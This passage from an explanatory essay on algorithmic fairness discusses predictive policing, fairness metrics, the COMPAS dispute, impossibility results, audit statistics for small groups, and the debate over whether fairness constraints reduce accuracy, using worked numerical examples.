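Jabri also found that, in and around the boxes on the maps, arrests for serious violent crime fell for white people without a matching fall for Black people. She found some evidence that traffic arrests of Black people increased. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result, because that experiment compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by an analyst, while Jabri compared places with and without directed patrols. An algorithm could be no worse than an analyst even if directed patrols of both kinds affect Black people more.

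Patrols don't always have this effect. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, found that patrols reduced serious violent crime by 25.3% and found no evidence of excessive arrests of minorities. Its forecasts focused on serious offenses. Reporting of these offenses depends less on whether police are nearby, which also limits feedback.

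Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which already sold its own patrol-planning software, took over some of Geolitica's staff and technology. Predictive policing has continued. Semsar and colleagues describe Baltimore's police as users of predictive tools since about 2018, and Isaac notes that most major American departments use some form of hot-spot policing, which can create the same feedback loop. Independent evaluations are still scarce, partly because the companies had not made their raw data public (The Markup, 2021).

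### When an error becomes a real difference

In the two-district example, A and B differ at first only in their records and patrols. But a record can change a person's prospects, so an error in the data can produce a real difference between groups.

Without calls from residents, police recorded 500 new offenses in A over 100 days and none in B. Suppose each offense gave a different person a criminal record, and local employers call back 40% of applicants without a record and 10% of those with one, as in the hiring example. If those 500 people each apply for one job, they will get about 50 callbacks. In B, 500 people who committed the same offenses but have no record will get about 200. A's residents will probably earn less as a result, and a bank with complete, accurate income figures will see that gap. Heavy policing may do other damage, since Lum and Isaac cite research that links it to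 worse mental and physical health.

The income gap would remain even with perfect measurement, and it would be structural if it is unjust for people in one district to lose work over offenses that were just as common in the other. Equal patrols would stop adding to the gap, but they would not restore the lost jobs or erase the records. If some people then turned to crime because they couldn't find work, district A would have more than 100 offenses a day, and even a perfect count of crime would seem to justify the patrols that had caused the difference.

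## What fairness metrics show under each kind of bias

Fairness metrics compare how a prediction tool treats different groups. If a police force's records have become inaccurate, the error may not show up in these metrics, because analysts usually calculate them from the same records. Measurement error, a real difference between groups, and noise can all produce the same value, so a metric is hard to interpret without outside evidence about the data.

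### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a tool gives each person a risk score S and flags those with high scores. D = 1 means the tool flags a person, and Y = 1 means the person has the outcome the tool is meant to predict, such as a new arrest. P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the tool flags.

Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

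Equal error rates require it to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. One mistake, a false positive, is to flag someone without the outcome. The other, a false negative, is to miss someone who has it:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, B)

Calibration, which Bakker and colleagues tested in credit scores, requires people with the same score to have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

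P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B)

If the tool gives only a flag or no flag, calibration means that the outcome rate among flagged people is the same in both groups, and so is the rate among unflagged people.

Mitchell and colleagues link these metrics to different points of view. Error rates matter to the people the tool assesses, since a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway. Calibration matters to the judge, who sees the score but doesn't know what the defendant will do. Demographic parity can be measured without data on outcomes, which is useful when those data are missing or wrong.

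### The two groups of 10,000

In the earlier worked example, 1,000 people in group A and 1,200 in group B offend. Police record 30% of A's offenders and 50% of B's, so 300 people in A and 600 in B have a record. Suppose a model trained on those records predicts them perfectly, so it flags exactly those 300 and 600 people. The last column of the table describes a second model, trained on perfect measurements of offending. Each cell gives A's figure, then B's.

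| | First model, checked against records | First model, checked against true offending | Second model, checked against true offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 3%, 6% | 3%, 6% | 10%, 12% |
| Share of people with the outcome whom it misses | 0%, 0% | 70%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Share of people without the outcome whom it flags | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Share of unflagged people who have the outcome | 0%, 0% | 7.2%, 6.4% | 0%, 0% |

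Measured against the records, the first model makes no errors and is perfectly calibrated. Measured against true offending, it misses 70% of A's offenders and 50% of B's. It is also slightly miscalibrated, since unflagged people in A are a little more likely to have offended than unflagged people in B. An auditor who has only the records cannot detect the missed offenders or the miscalibration.

The second model flags 1,000 people in A and 1,200 in B. It makes no mistakes, so only demographic parity registers the remaining gap.

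In both the first and last columns, the model fails demographic parity and passes everything else. But unequal policing causes most of the gap in the first column, while social conditions cause all of it in the last. Failing demographic parity also doesn't show that a difference is unjust, since the second model would flag the same 10% and 12% if B simply had more young people.

All three metrics can also miss both biases at once. If police recorded only 25% of B's offenders, each group would have 300 people on record, and the first model would pass every test on the records. B would still live under harsher conditions, and police would still record the groups unequally. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a comparable result in hiring. Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the outcome was equally common in each group. The usual metrics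 then showed parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

The apparent size of a gap also depends on whether one compares favorable or unfavorable outcomes. US employment regulators use a loose version of demographic parity called the four-fifths rule. Mayson explains that they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The first model flags people in B twice as often as people in A (6% versus 3%). If going unflagged is the favorable outcome, 94% of B and 97% of A receive it, and the ratio of 0.97 easily passes the rule.

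Noise can produce unequal error rates even when the data has neither kind of bias. In the earlier example of thin credit files, the scores were calibrated and the two groups were equally risky, but the lender turned away 36% of the people in group A who would have repaid and 68% of those in group B.

Selective labels cause a different problem, because nobody can calculate error rates without outcomes. In the earlier example, the officer approved 600 of the 1,000 loan applicants with the same score, and 540 of them repaid. If none of the other 400 would have repaid, the bank turned away no good borrowers. If all of them would have, it turned away 400 of 940 good borrowers, or 43%. The bank's records are compatible with either figure. Mitchell and colleagues add that a metric covers only the people an organization applies its tool to, so a test on arrested people can miss unfairness in whom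 police arrest.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics began in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had labeled Black people high risk 1.9 times as often as white people (Green 2022, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). ProPublica called the tool biased against Black people because of this difference in error rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that about the same share of high-risk defendants of each race went on to have a new arrest, which is a form of calibration.

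Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why they occurred together. In ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had a new arrest. The following formula connects a group's base rate, p, to the other quantities in the dispute:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

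Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that 510 of 1,000 Black defendants will have a new arrest, and that the tool flags 60% of those 510, or 306 people. If its precision is also 60%, those 306 are 60% of everyone it flags. It therefore flags 510 people in all, including 204 who will have no new arrest. Those 204 are 42% of the 490 defendants with no new arrest.

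Among 1,000 white defendants, 390 will have a new arrest. With the same precision and false negative rate, the tool flags 234 of them and 156 of the 610 with no new arrest, or only 26%. The first tool in the table works this way, while the second has equal error rates.

| Per 1,000 defendants | First tool, Black | First tool, white | Second tool, Black | Second tool, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
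| Flagged, with a new arrest | 306 | 234 | 306 | 234 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 204 | 156 | 147 | 183 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 68% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% | 30% | 30% |

With the second tool, a flagged Black defendant has a 68% chance of a new arrest, compared with 56% for a flagged white defendant. A judge who learned this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

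ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk. Some critics thought a cutoff of 7 made more sense, but Chouldechova found that error rates differed substantially at that cutoff too.

How much the difference matters depends on what a high-risk label leads to. If the label added two years to a sentence, the first tool would add an average of 10 months to the sentences of Black defendants who would not be arrested again, and about 6 months to those of comparable white defendants. If the label instead led to help with housing or drug treatment, the same tool would give Black defendants more of that help.

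### Why unequal base rates cause a conflict

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a general version of this result. It uses a strict form of calibration, in which, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome, and so on for every other score. It also requires balance, meaning that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it.

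Call the average score h for people with the outcome and l for people without it. Strict calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

pA = pA × h + (1 − pA) × l

pB = pB × h + (1 − pB) × l

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

pA − pB = (pA − pB) × (h − l)

If the base rates differ, h − l must equal 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. So only perfect prediction can meet all the requirements. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates.

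When groups have different base rates, demographic parity also conflicts with the other two metrics. A tool with equal error rates can then flag equal shares of both groups only if it flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore concludes that meeting both metrics requires selecting people at random. Calibrated scores cannot satisfy demographic parity either, because equal average scores would require equal base rates.

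*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) derives all of these conflicts from a single framework and adds a broader result. If the two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference between them, however many metrics the tool already satisfies and even when base rates are equal. This is a good reason not to certify a tool as fair just because it has passed a fixed list of tests. However, the theorem counts every difference in the data as a potential violation, including many that might not concern anyone, such as one group being slightly older.

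Label bias can create a conflict between calibration and equal error rates. In the version of the worked example with equal social conditions, 1,000 people offend in each group, but police record 300 in A and 500 in B. An imperfect tool could be calibrated and have equal error rates for true offending, because the true base rates are the same. It could not do both for recorded offending, because the recorded base rates differ.

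### What rearrest hides on both sides

Although ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the right metric, both used new arrests as the outcome. The people ProPublica counted as false positives had no new arrest, but some may have committed crimes that police never solved. Northpointe's figures would also count such people as not reoffending.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that in the last example 600 of the 1,000 defendants in each group actually reoffend. Police catch 510 of the Black reoffenders and 390 of the white ones, and arrest nobody who is innocent. Suppose also that the first tool flags 60% of reoffenders, whether or not police catch them.

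| First tool | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 71% | 92% |
| People with no new arrest whom the tool flags | 42% | 26% |
| People who do not reoffend whom the tool flags | 37.5% | 7.5% |

Of the white defendants with no new arrest, 210 reoffend, and the tool flags 126 of them. If those flags count as correct, the tool wrongly flags only 30 of the 400 white defendants who do not reoffend, compared with 150 of the 400 Black defendants who do not. ProPublica's complaint would then be stronger than it appeared from its figures, and Northpointe's defense would fail, because 71% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 92% of flagged white defendants.

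If police arrested a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones, the correction would go in the opposite direction. This is possible for robbery and assault, given the arrest rates Fogliato and colleagues found. The size and direction of the correction therefore depend on arrest rates that nobody knows exactly.

### Small groups and noisy metrics

A metric is an estimate, so it also contains noise. Auditors often calculate one number for each group and compare the gap between groups with a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points. This works badly when groups differ greatly in size, as they often do when auditors combine traits to look at groups such as Black women over 50.

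Suppose a tool flags 20% of people in every group, so there is no real disparity. In a random sample of 20 people from one group, the share flagged will differ from 20% by more than 10 points about 16% of the time. An auditor who treats any such difference as a disparity and checks 20 groups this way should expect about three false alarms. A 10-point threshold can also miss large, well-established differences. In the worked example, the first model flags 3% of A and 6% of B, a gap of 3 points. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 3.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

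*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test that accounts for sample size. The test first counts how many people the tool favors and disfavors, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the gap. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior assumption about the share of people in each of the four categories and updates it with the data. By default, the prior treats every combination of shares as equally plausible. The method draws many combinations from the updated estimate, calculates the gap for each one, and uses the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval. With either method, a gap counts as a disparity only if the interval excludes zero.

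They also calculate how large a group must be before a disparity can be detected. If a tool rejects 30% of people overall, a group of 10 counts as significantly disadvantaged only if at least six of its members are rejected. If the tool rejects half of all people, at least nine of the 10 must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members to count. In a group of 34, everyone would be rejected by chance almost 3% of the time.

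Ferrara and colleagues tried the method on real data by training their own model on the COMPAS dataset, using 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small group, the gap exceeded a 10-point threshold in roughly half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all of them. In census data on income, the test found a significant disparity for a large group whose gap was below the threshold.

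*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, uses the tests as part of a wider case against audits that rely on single numbers. (The thesis uses "structural" in another sense, for networks, rankings and other relationships between people.) One of its objections is that opposite biases within a model can cancel out and leave equal outcomes. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to predict people's group from the reasons for the first model's decisions. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. But it might also do so because the groups differ in something relevant, such as their repayment histories, so a positive result still needs interpretation.

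Tests like these help auditors avoid mistaking noise for disparity, but a result that is not significant may only mean that the group is too small for the test to detect a gap. In a very large group, a statistically significant gap may be too small to matter. An auditor who tests 60 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about three false alarms unless she corrects for the number of tests. Neither the tests nor this correction addresses bias in the records.

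### What each metric takes for granted

Fairness metrics cannot distinguish statistical from structural bias, so choosing a metric requires an assumption about the data. Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that recorded traits closely match the real ones. "We're all equal" means that the groups hardly differ in the real traits that matter for the decision. This second assumption can be a claim that the groups really are equal, or a choice to treat them as equal because any difference comes from circumstances beyond people's control, such as bad schools.

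Different assumptions about the data support different policies. If records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar real traits similarly. If the groups have equal real traits but the records distort them differently, giving the groups similar outcomes doesn't introduce a difference between them.

A policy can be unfair if it rests on a wrong assumption. Suppose a city wants to fill 900 places in a compulsory supervision program with offenders from the worked example. If it trusts the records, it takes 300 people from A and 600 from B. If it assumes that the groups offend equally, it takes 450 from each. B has 1.2 times as many offenders as A, so giving every offender the same chance of selection would mean taking 409 from A and 491 from B. Assuming equal offending comes closer here, but only because the example has a large gap in detection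 and a small one in offending.

Friedler and colleagues' two readings of "we're all equal" have the same mathematical effect, but Hertweck and colleagues, who again separate potential from ability, argue that the readings differ morally. They illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which a lender's files show women repaying less often than men. Clerks may let men pay late without recording it, in which case the files mismeasure people who repay equally well. Or women may more often be single parents and find it harder to repay. The files would then be accurate, but the difference might still be unjust.

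In both cases, women are not responsible for the difference that counts against them. If that makes mismeasurement unfair, the same reasoning should apply to unjust circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a rule that a decision-maker should use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either mismeasurement or unjust circumstances caused the measured difference between them.

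Applying the rule means deciding which circumstances are unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children. If the habit is more common in one culture and raises test scores, some philosophers would see no injustice in the resulting gap, while others would object that children don't choose their parents. Only the second group would say the rule requires demographic parity.

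Hertweck and colleagues then use two counterexamples to reject the rule as a general principle. They conclude that knowing whether the differences between groups are just is not enough to decide whether to enforce demographic parity.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) suggest in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that a prediction's effect on the person who receives it also matters. A job interview benefits almost any qualified applicant. A loan benefits someone who can repay it but harms someone who will default. They also give the example of a preventive treatment with severe side effects, which is worth having only for people who would otherwise get a deadly disease.

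Suppose pollution from an illegally sited factory gives the disease to 20% of group B, compared with 10% of group A. The cause is unjust and the groups may have had equal potential for good health, so demographic parity is the right metric under the candidate rule. But if doctors treated 15% of each group, some people in B would miss treatment they needed, and some in A would suffer side effects from treatment they didn't need. Equal error rates would serve both groups better, as long as doctors had not underdiagnosed either one.

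### Should accurate data about an unequal society be called biased?

People who agree on what the data contain can still disagree about whether to call a real but unjust difference "bias". A practical argument for reserving the word for error is that whether a record matches reality is a question of fact, which people with different politics can investigate together. Judging a real difference unjust also depends on moral views, and calling it bias may suggest that a statistician can fix it. Chouldechova draws a similar line, describing fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. She notes that researchers on educational testing call a calibrated test free from "predictive bias", a technical term that does not cover whether schools are fair.

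Under the narrow definition of bias, people who hear "no bias found" may conclude that nothing is wrong, even when the data accurately reflect unfair pay. Somebody must also still make moral choices, such as which crimes to count or which abilities a test should measure.

Mayson distinguishes distortion in the data, as when arrests misrepresent offending, from differences between groups in the event itself, and she is concerned about both. She compares prediction to a mirror of the past. If the past was unequal, an accurate prediction will be unequal too. In her view, altering the algorithm to produce equal predictions would distort them without changing the underlying inequality.

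She stresses that such differences reflect social and economic divisions rather than any group's innate tendency to commit crime, and that they vary by offense. Most people in senior jobs at financial firms, for example, are white men, and people in those jobs commit a disproportionate share of major financial crimes. A tool that predicted those crimes would rank groups very differently from one that predicted street robbery.

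She recommends that courts not use the prediction at all if developers cannot correct a distortion. If the data are accurate, she thinks courts can use it but should respond to high risk with support instead of detention wherever possible. This avoids treating an accurate score as a reason to punish, but courts must still show that their data on serious crime are accurate enough, which is difficult.

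Green objects to judging fairness one decision at a time. He distinguishes formal equality, which means treating similar people alike when a decision is made, from substantive equality, which aims to end the social hierarchies that make people's situations unequal. A college that judges all applicants by the same accurate grades satisfies formal equality, but it will perpetuate racial inequality if Black students went to worse schools. On this view, a tool can pass a fairness test and still make an unjust institution look legitimate, so accurate data is a weak defense for using the tool.

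Green also argues that the conflict between metrics looks inescapable only because analysts study each decision in isolation. He proposes reducing the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows an unfavorable one. If better schools and housing made base rates equal, calibration and equal error rates could both hold. If a high-risk label led to a text message about a court date instead of two more years in prison, unequal false positive rates would do little harm.

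But neither change disproves the theorem, and equalizing base rates could take decades. A judge deciding today whom to release still faces unequal base rates, so any method she uses will fail at least one of the tests.

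## Which corrections suit which bias

An analyst who finds a gap between groups can collect new data, adjust the old data, change how an organization uses its predictions, or try to change the conditions behind the gap. To choose among these, it helps to ask five questions in order:

1. What is the true outcome?
2. Who is missing from the data?
3. Does recording differ by group?
4. What gap would remain under perfect measurement?
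5. What caused that gap?

The order matters because nobody can say who is missing, for example, before deciding what the data should describe.

### What is the true outcome?

If a hospital wants to find its sickest patients, medical spending is the wrong thing to predict, and a count of chronic diseases is better. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to compare several possible outcomes before choosing one to predict.

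Switching to a different outcome assumes that the new one is closer to the truth for every group. The new outcome may also be rarer, which makes predictions noisier. Suppose a court cares only about violence, and police rearrest 4,000 of 10,000 released defendants, but only 300 for a violent crime. A model trained on violent rearrests predicts a more relevant outcome but has far fewer cases to learn from. The new outcome can also bring its own bias, since robbery arrests may understate offending by Black people while drug arrests overstate it.

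### Who is missing?

If a sample includes some people at a higher rate than others, the analyst can reweight it. The probation-office sample in the worked example included 20% of the people in group B who had a record and 10% of everyone else, which raised B's recorded rate from 6% to 11.3%. An analyst who knows those two percentages can count each sampled person in B with a record as five people and each of the others as ten. The 120 people with a record then represent 600, the other 940 in B represent 9,400, and the rate returns to 6%.

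Analysts seldom know how likely each group is to be included in the data. Pollsters, for example, can't tell how much more likely voters are than nonvoters to answer the phone, so they weight by traits such as age and education. This works only if the people who answer resemble those of the same age and education who don't.

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who had no chance of entering the data, such as loan applicants whom a computer always rejects. The lender needs a new sample, which it can get by approving some of these applicants at random. If it approves 400 and a quarter default at a loss of $5,000 each, the information costs $500,000, less whatever the lender earns from the other 300.

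Reweighting also leaves errors in the records untouched. The corrected figure of 6% is still only half of B's true rate of offending.

### Does recording differ by group?

Researchers usually correct for unequal recording with a validation sample, a small random sample that they measure more carefully and use to correct the full data. Suppose they interview 1,000 people from each group in the worked example. They find 100 offenders in A, 30 of whom have a police record, and 120 in B, 60 of whom do. The detection rates are 30% and 50%, and dividing the 300 and 600 recorded offenders by those rates gives the true totals of 1,000 and 1,200.

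This correction assumes that people answer honestly. If members of one group are less willing to admit offenses, it adds a new bias. It also makes the estimate less precise. The police records gave a precise but wrong ratio of 2.0. The interviews gave the correct ratio of 1.2, but the confidence interval is about 0.9 to 1.5, so the researchers can't rule out that the groups offend equally.

When the recorded outcome is someone's judgment, repeated measurement can reveal part of the error. An employer can ask each manager to rate the same work twice to expose what Chew and colleagues treat as momentary lapses. It can also ask several managers to rate the same worker to expose individual managers' habits. But if every manager underrates group B, their ratings will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the bias. The employer would then need a different kind of measure, such as a work test graded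 by someone who can't see the names.

If no better outcome or validation sample is available, the analyst can still report bounds. Suppose she is confident that police almost never record innocent people, and that they are between 1 and 1.8 times as likely to record an offender in B as in A. The recorded ratio of 2.0 then implies a true ratio between 1.1 and 2.0, so B offends more. If the upper limit were 2.5 instead of 1.8, the true ratio could be as low as 0.8, and she could no longer tell which group offends more. Bounds fail when they are too wide to be useful or when the assumed limits are wrong.

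### Missing people compared with wrong labels

An organization with a limited budget may have to choose between finding people missing from its data and correcting the records it already has. Ceccon and colleagues compared the two problems using seven datasets widely used in fairness research. Five are tables covering income, employment, credit, new arrests and local crime rates, and two are collections of medical images.

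In some runs, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others, they kept everyone but changed the same shares of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. They did not alter the test data. They trained three common types of model on the tables and neural networks on the images, and repeated each run ten times.

The table gives their results for neural networks on the X-rays and for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the rest. Everyone with a favorable label should get a favorable prediction, and the figures show how many percentage points more often those in the advantaged group did. For X-rays, a diagnosis counts as favorable because it leads to treatment. Proxy strength measures how well a model can guess people's group from the other variables, given as an AUC from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

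| Data and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income, unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
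| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Flipping a fifth of women's favorable labels in the income data did as much damage as removing every woman. In most of the other datasets, removing the whole group changed the gap little or narrowed it.

Label bias did the most harm where proxies were strong. When a model can infer group membership from proxies, false labels lead it to treat that group worse. Otherwise, they lead it to predict favorable outcomes less often for everyone. In the employment data, the model missed more people with favorable labels in both groups, so both were harmed even though the gap between them was small. Dropping the variable most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced unfairness in the income data, but dropping the strongest proxy for race in the employment data barely helped.

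In six of eight comparisons where a fifth of the labels were wrong, leaving out the disadvantaged group produced a smaller gap than including it. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the results suggest that adding badly labeled people may not help, but they are weaker evidence that leaving them out does.

The effect of underrepresenting a group probably depends on how similar it is to the others. A model trained only on men can work for women if the same facts predict the outcome for both. This is less likely in Suresh and Guttag's example of heart attacks if the warning signs differ between the sexes. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, high-quality data on disadvantaged groups for testing before using it for training.

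A more basic problem is that the original labels may already have been wrong. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased only in the sense that it was randomly sampled from the original datasets. The COMPAS labels record new arrests. If police missed as many reoffenders as in the earlier invented example, 18% of the favorable labels for Black defendants and 34% of those for white defendants would be false before anyone flipped a label. The COMPAS row therefore shows the effect of adding label bias to data that may already have had it.

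Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to detect label bias without outside data, by checking whether a model ranks one group's outcomes less accurately. This measure rose in nearly all the datasets as they flipped more labels, though only barely in COMPAS. But thin credit files also make a group's outcomes harder to predict, even if every label is correct. A high reading is therefore a reason to collect a validation sample rather than to change labels. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell faulty data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

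### What gap would remain, and what caused it?

In the worked example, group A has 1,000 offenders and group B has 1,200. This gap would remain even with perfect measurement, so adjusting the data to remove it would make the data less accurate. A city that planned a rehabilitation program for 1,100 offenders in each group would have 100 places too many for A and 100 too few for B.

A city that accepts the figures can still change how it uses them. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should treat a prediction as part of an intervention and judge it by what happens to people. They cite a randomized trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of an early-warning system in Wisconsin, which predicts which pupils will drop out, suggested little or no benefit. The studies differ in many ways, but a warning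 can help a student only if someone responds to it in a useful way.

Changing the decision rule works only if the people making the decisions follow the new one. Liu and colleagues note that officials who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. They also report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after a 2017 reform brought in a risk assessment tool, but warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms.

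A rule for sharing out places also can't create more of them. If the city has 900 rehabilitation places for 2,200 offenders, 1,300 people will go without under any rule. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that adding resources may do more good than reallocating them.

If the remaining gap comes from an unjust arrangement, the direct remedy is to change that arrangement, for instance by raising women's pay or improving B's schools. This requires knowing the cause. If B has more offenders because more of its members are young, better schools may have other benefits but won't remove that source of the gap. Even the right reform can take years, and existing criminal records and credit histories will continue to affect people unless the way employers and lenders use them also changes.

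### The dispute over what fairness costs

Fairness constraints are a common way to change a decision rule. They require a model to meet a metric such as demographic parity, even if another model would predict the recorded outcome more accurately. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai dispute the view that such constraints endanger the public. They quote Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that meeting common definitions of fairness must, in theory, reduce public safety.

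Suppose a court can detain 100 people from two groups of equal size. In group A, 40 people have a 50% chance of rearrest, and in group B, 60 do. Everyone else has a 30% chance. Detaining the 100 riskiest people prevents 50 rearrests on average. Demographic parity requires detaining 50 from each group, so the court releases ten people from B with a 50% chance and detains ten from A with a 30% chance, which lowers the average to 48.

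Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the court wants to prevent crimes, not rearrests. If police catch 50% of A's reoffenders and 90% of B's, and never arrest an innocent person, the ten people from A have a 60% chance of reoffending and the ten from B a 56% chance. Parity then prevents slightly more crime. It does so in this example whenever police are more than 1.67 times as likely to catch a reoffender from B as one from A. Below that ratio, parity prevents less crime, and if police catch a smaller share of B's reoffenders than of A's, the loss is larger than the rearrest figures suggest.

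A constraint usually lowers accuracy on the recorded outcome if the original model was the best available for predicting that outcome. Whether it also lowers accuracy on the true outcome depends on the size and direction of the label bias.

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, extends the argument to hiring, where a model may predict how closely applicants resemble current employees instead of how well they would do the job. He adds that some fairness definitions, such as equal error rates, include accuracy and so can't conflict with it. This second argument is weaker, because if a tool is wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, a developer can equalize the error rates by making the tool worse for group A.

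Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently, which is a better reason to doubt that fairness reduces accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that companies should have to look for the less discriminatory models. In such cases, making a system fairer may require little more than that search.

### Testing the COMPAS evidence

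Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used the COMPAS data that ProPublica published to compare the risk scores of Black defendants with those of other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. One method gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of people, another matched similar people, and a third used a machine-learning technique called a causal forest. The researchers estimate that being Black raised a person's risk score by 12% to 19%.

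This is weak evidence that race itself caused the difference. COMPAS does not use race, so any effect must come through other information. The researchers say they adjusted for criminal history, but their list of variables has no count of earlier arrests. It includes sex, year of birth, marital status, and legal and custody status. Two defendants could match on all of these even if one had a single earlier arrest and the other had five. The estimate may therefore partly reflect differences in criminal records, whether those came from policing, offending or both.

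The researchers then trained a logistic regression model on the same data. In the original data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. In the model's predictions they were 2.66 times as likely, which the researchers describe as AI amplifying the bias in its training data. However, the model was predicting COMPAS's own score, so the result shows that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerated the disparities in its scores. It doesn't show that COMPAS exaggerated disparities in arrests.

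Turning a model's probabilities into yes-or-no labels tends to exaggerate differences between groups. If 60% of one kind of defendant and 40% of another have high scores, a model trained to be right as often as possible will label everyone of the first kind high risk and nobody of the second. A court could avoid this by using the probabilities themselves.

Finally, the researchers applied fairness constraints and compared the predictions with new arrests over two years. These results combine their tables for Black and non-Black defendants, 1,244 people in total. Each constrained model is compared with its own standard model.

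| Model | Labeled high risk | High risk, no new arrest | Low risk, new arrest | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 23 | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Standard | 431 | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The parity model made the two groups' rates nearly equal by labeling about 98% of each group low risk. It was therefore close to a model that labels everyone low risk, which would have been right 65% of the time. This result can't show whether parity corrects a racial bias in arrests, because the model changed the total number of high-risk labels much more than it changed who got them. A fairer test would keep that total fixed, as in the example with 100 detention places.

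The constraint on error rates lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and narrowed the racial gap in high-risk labels among people with no new arrest. The standard model labeled 27% of these Black defendants and 10% of the others high risk, while the constrained model labeled 8% and 3%. Accuracy counts wrong high-risk labels and wrong low-risk labels equally. The constrained model wrongly labeled 102 fewer people high risk, but it gave a low-risk label to 110 more people whom police later arrested. Someone who cares most about unnecessary detention would see a large improvement, while someone who cares most about crime might consider the constrained model worse.

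The researchers argue that extra mistakes of the second kind needn't harm the public, because arrests are a biased measure of crime. But all 110 of those people did have a new arrest. To show that labeling them low risk was harmless, the researchers would need two numbers that the data don't contain: how many of the 110 had committed no serious crime, and how many of the people with no new arrest had committed one.

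Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further and say that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If that were strictly true, nobody could tell whether a constraint corrected arrest bias or made it worse. But they also rely on the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, citing figures that put Black people at 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. So some evidence about offending exists, though it is imperfect and supports a correction for drug crimes much better than one for robbery or assault.

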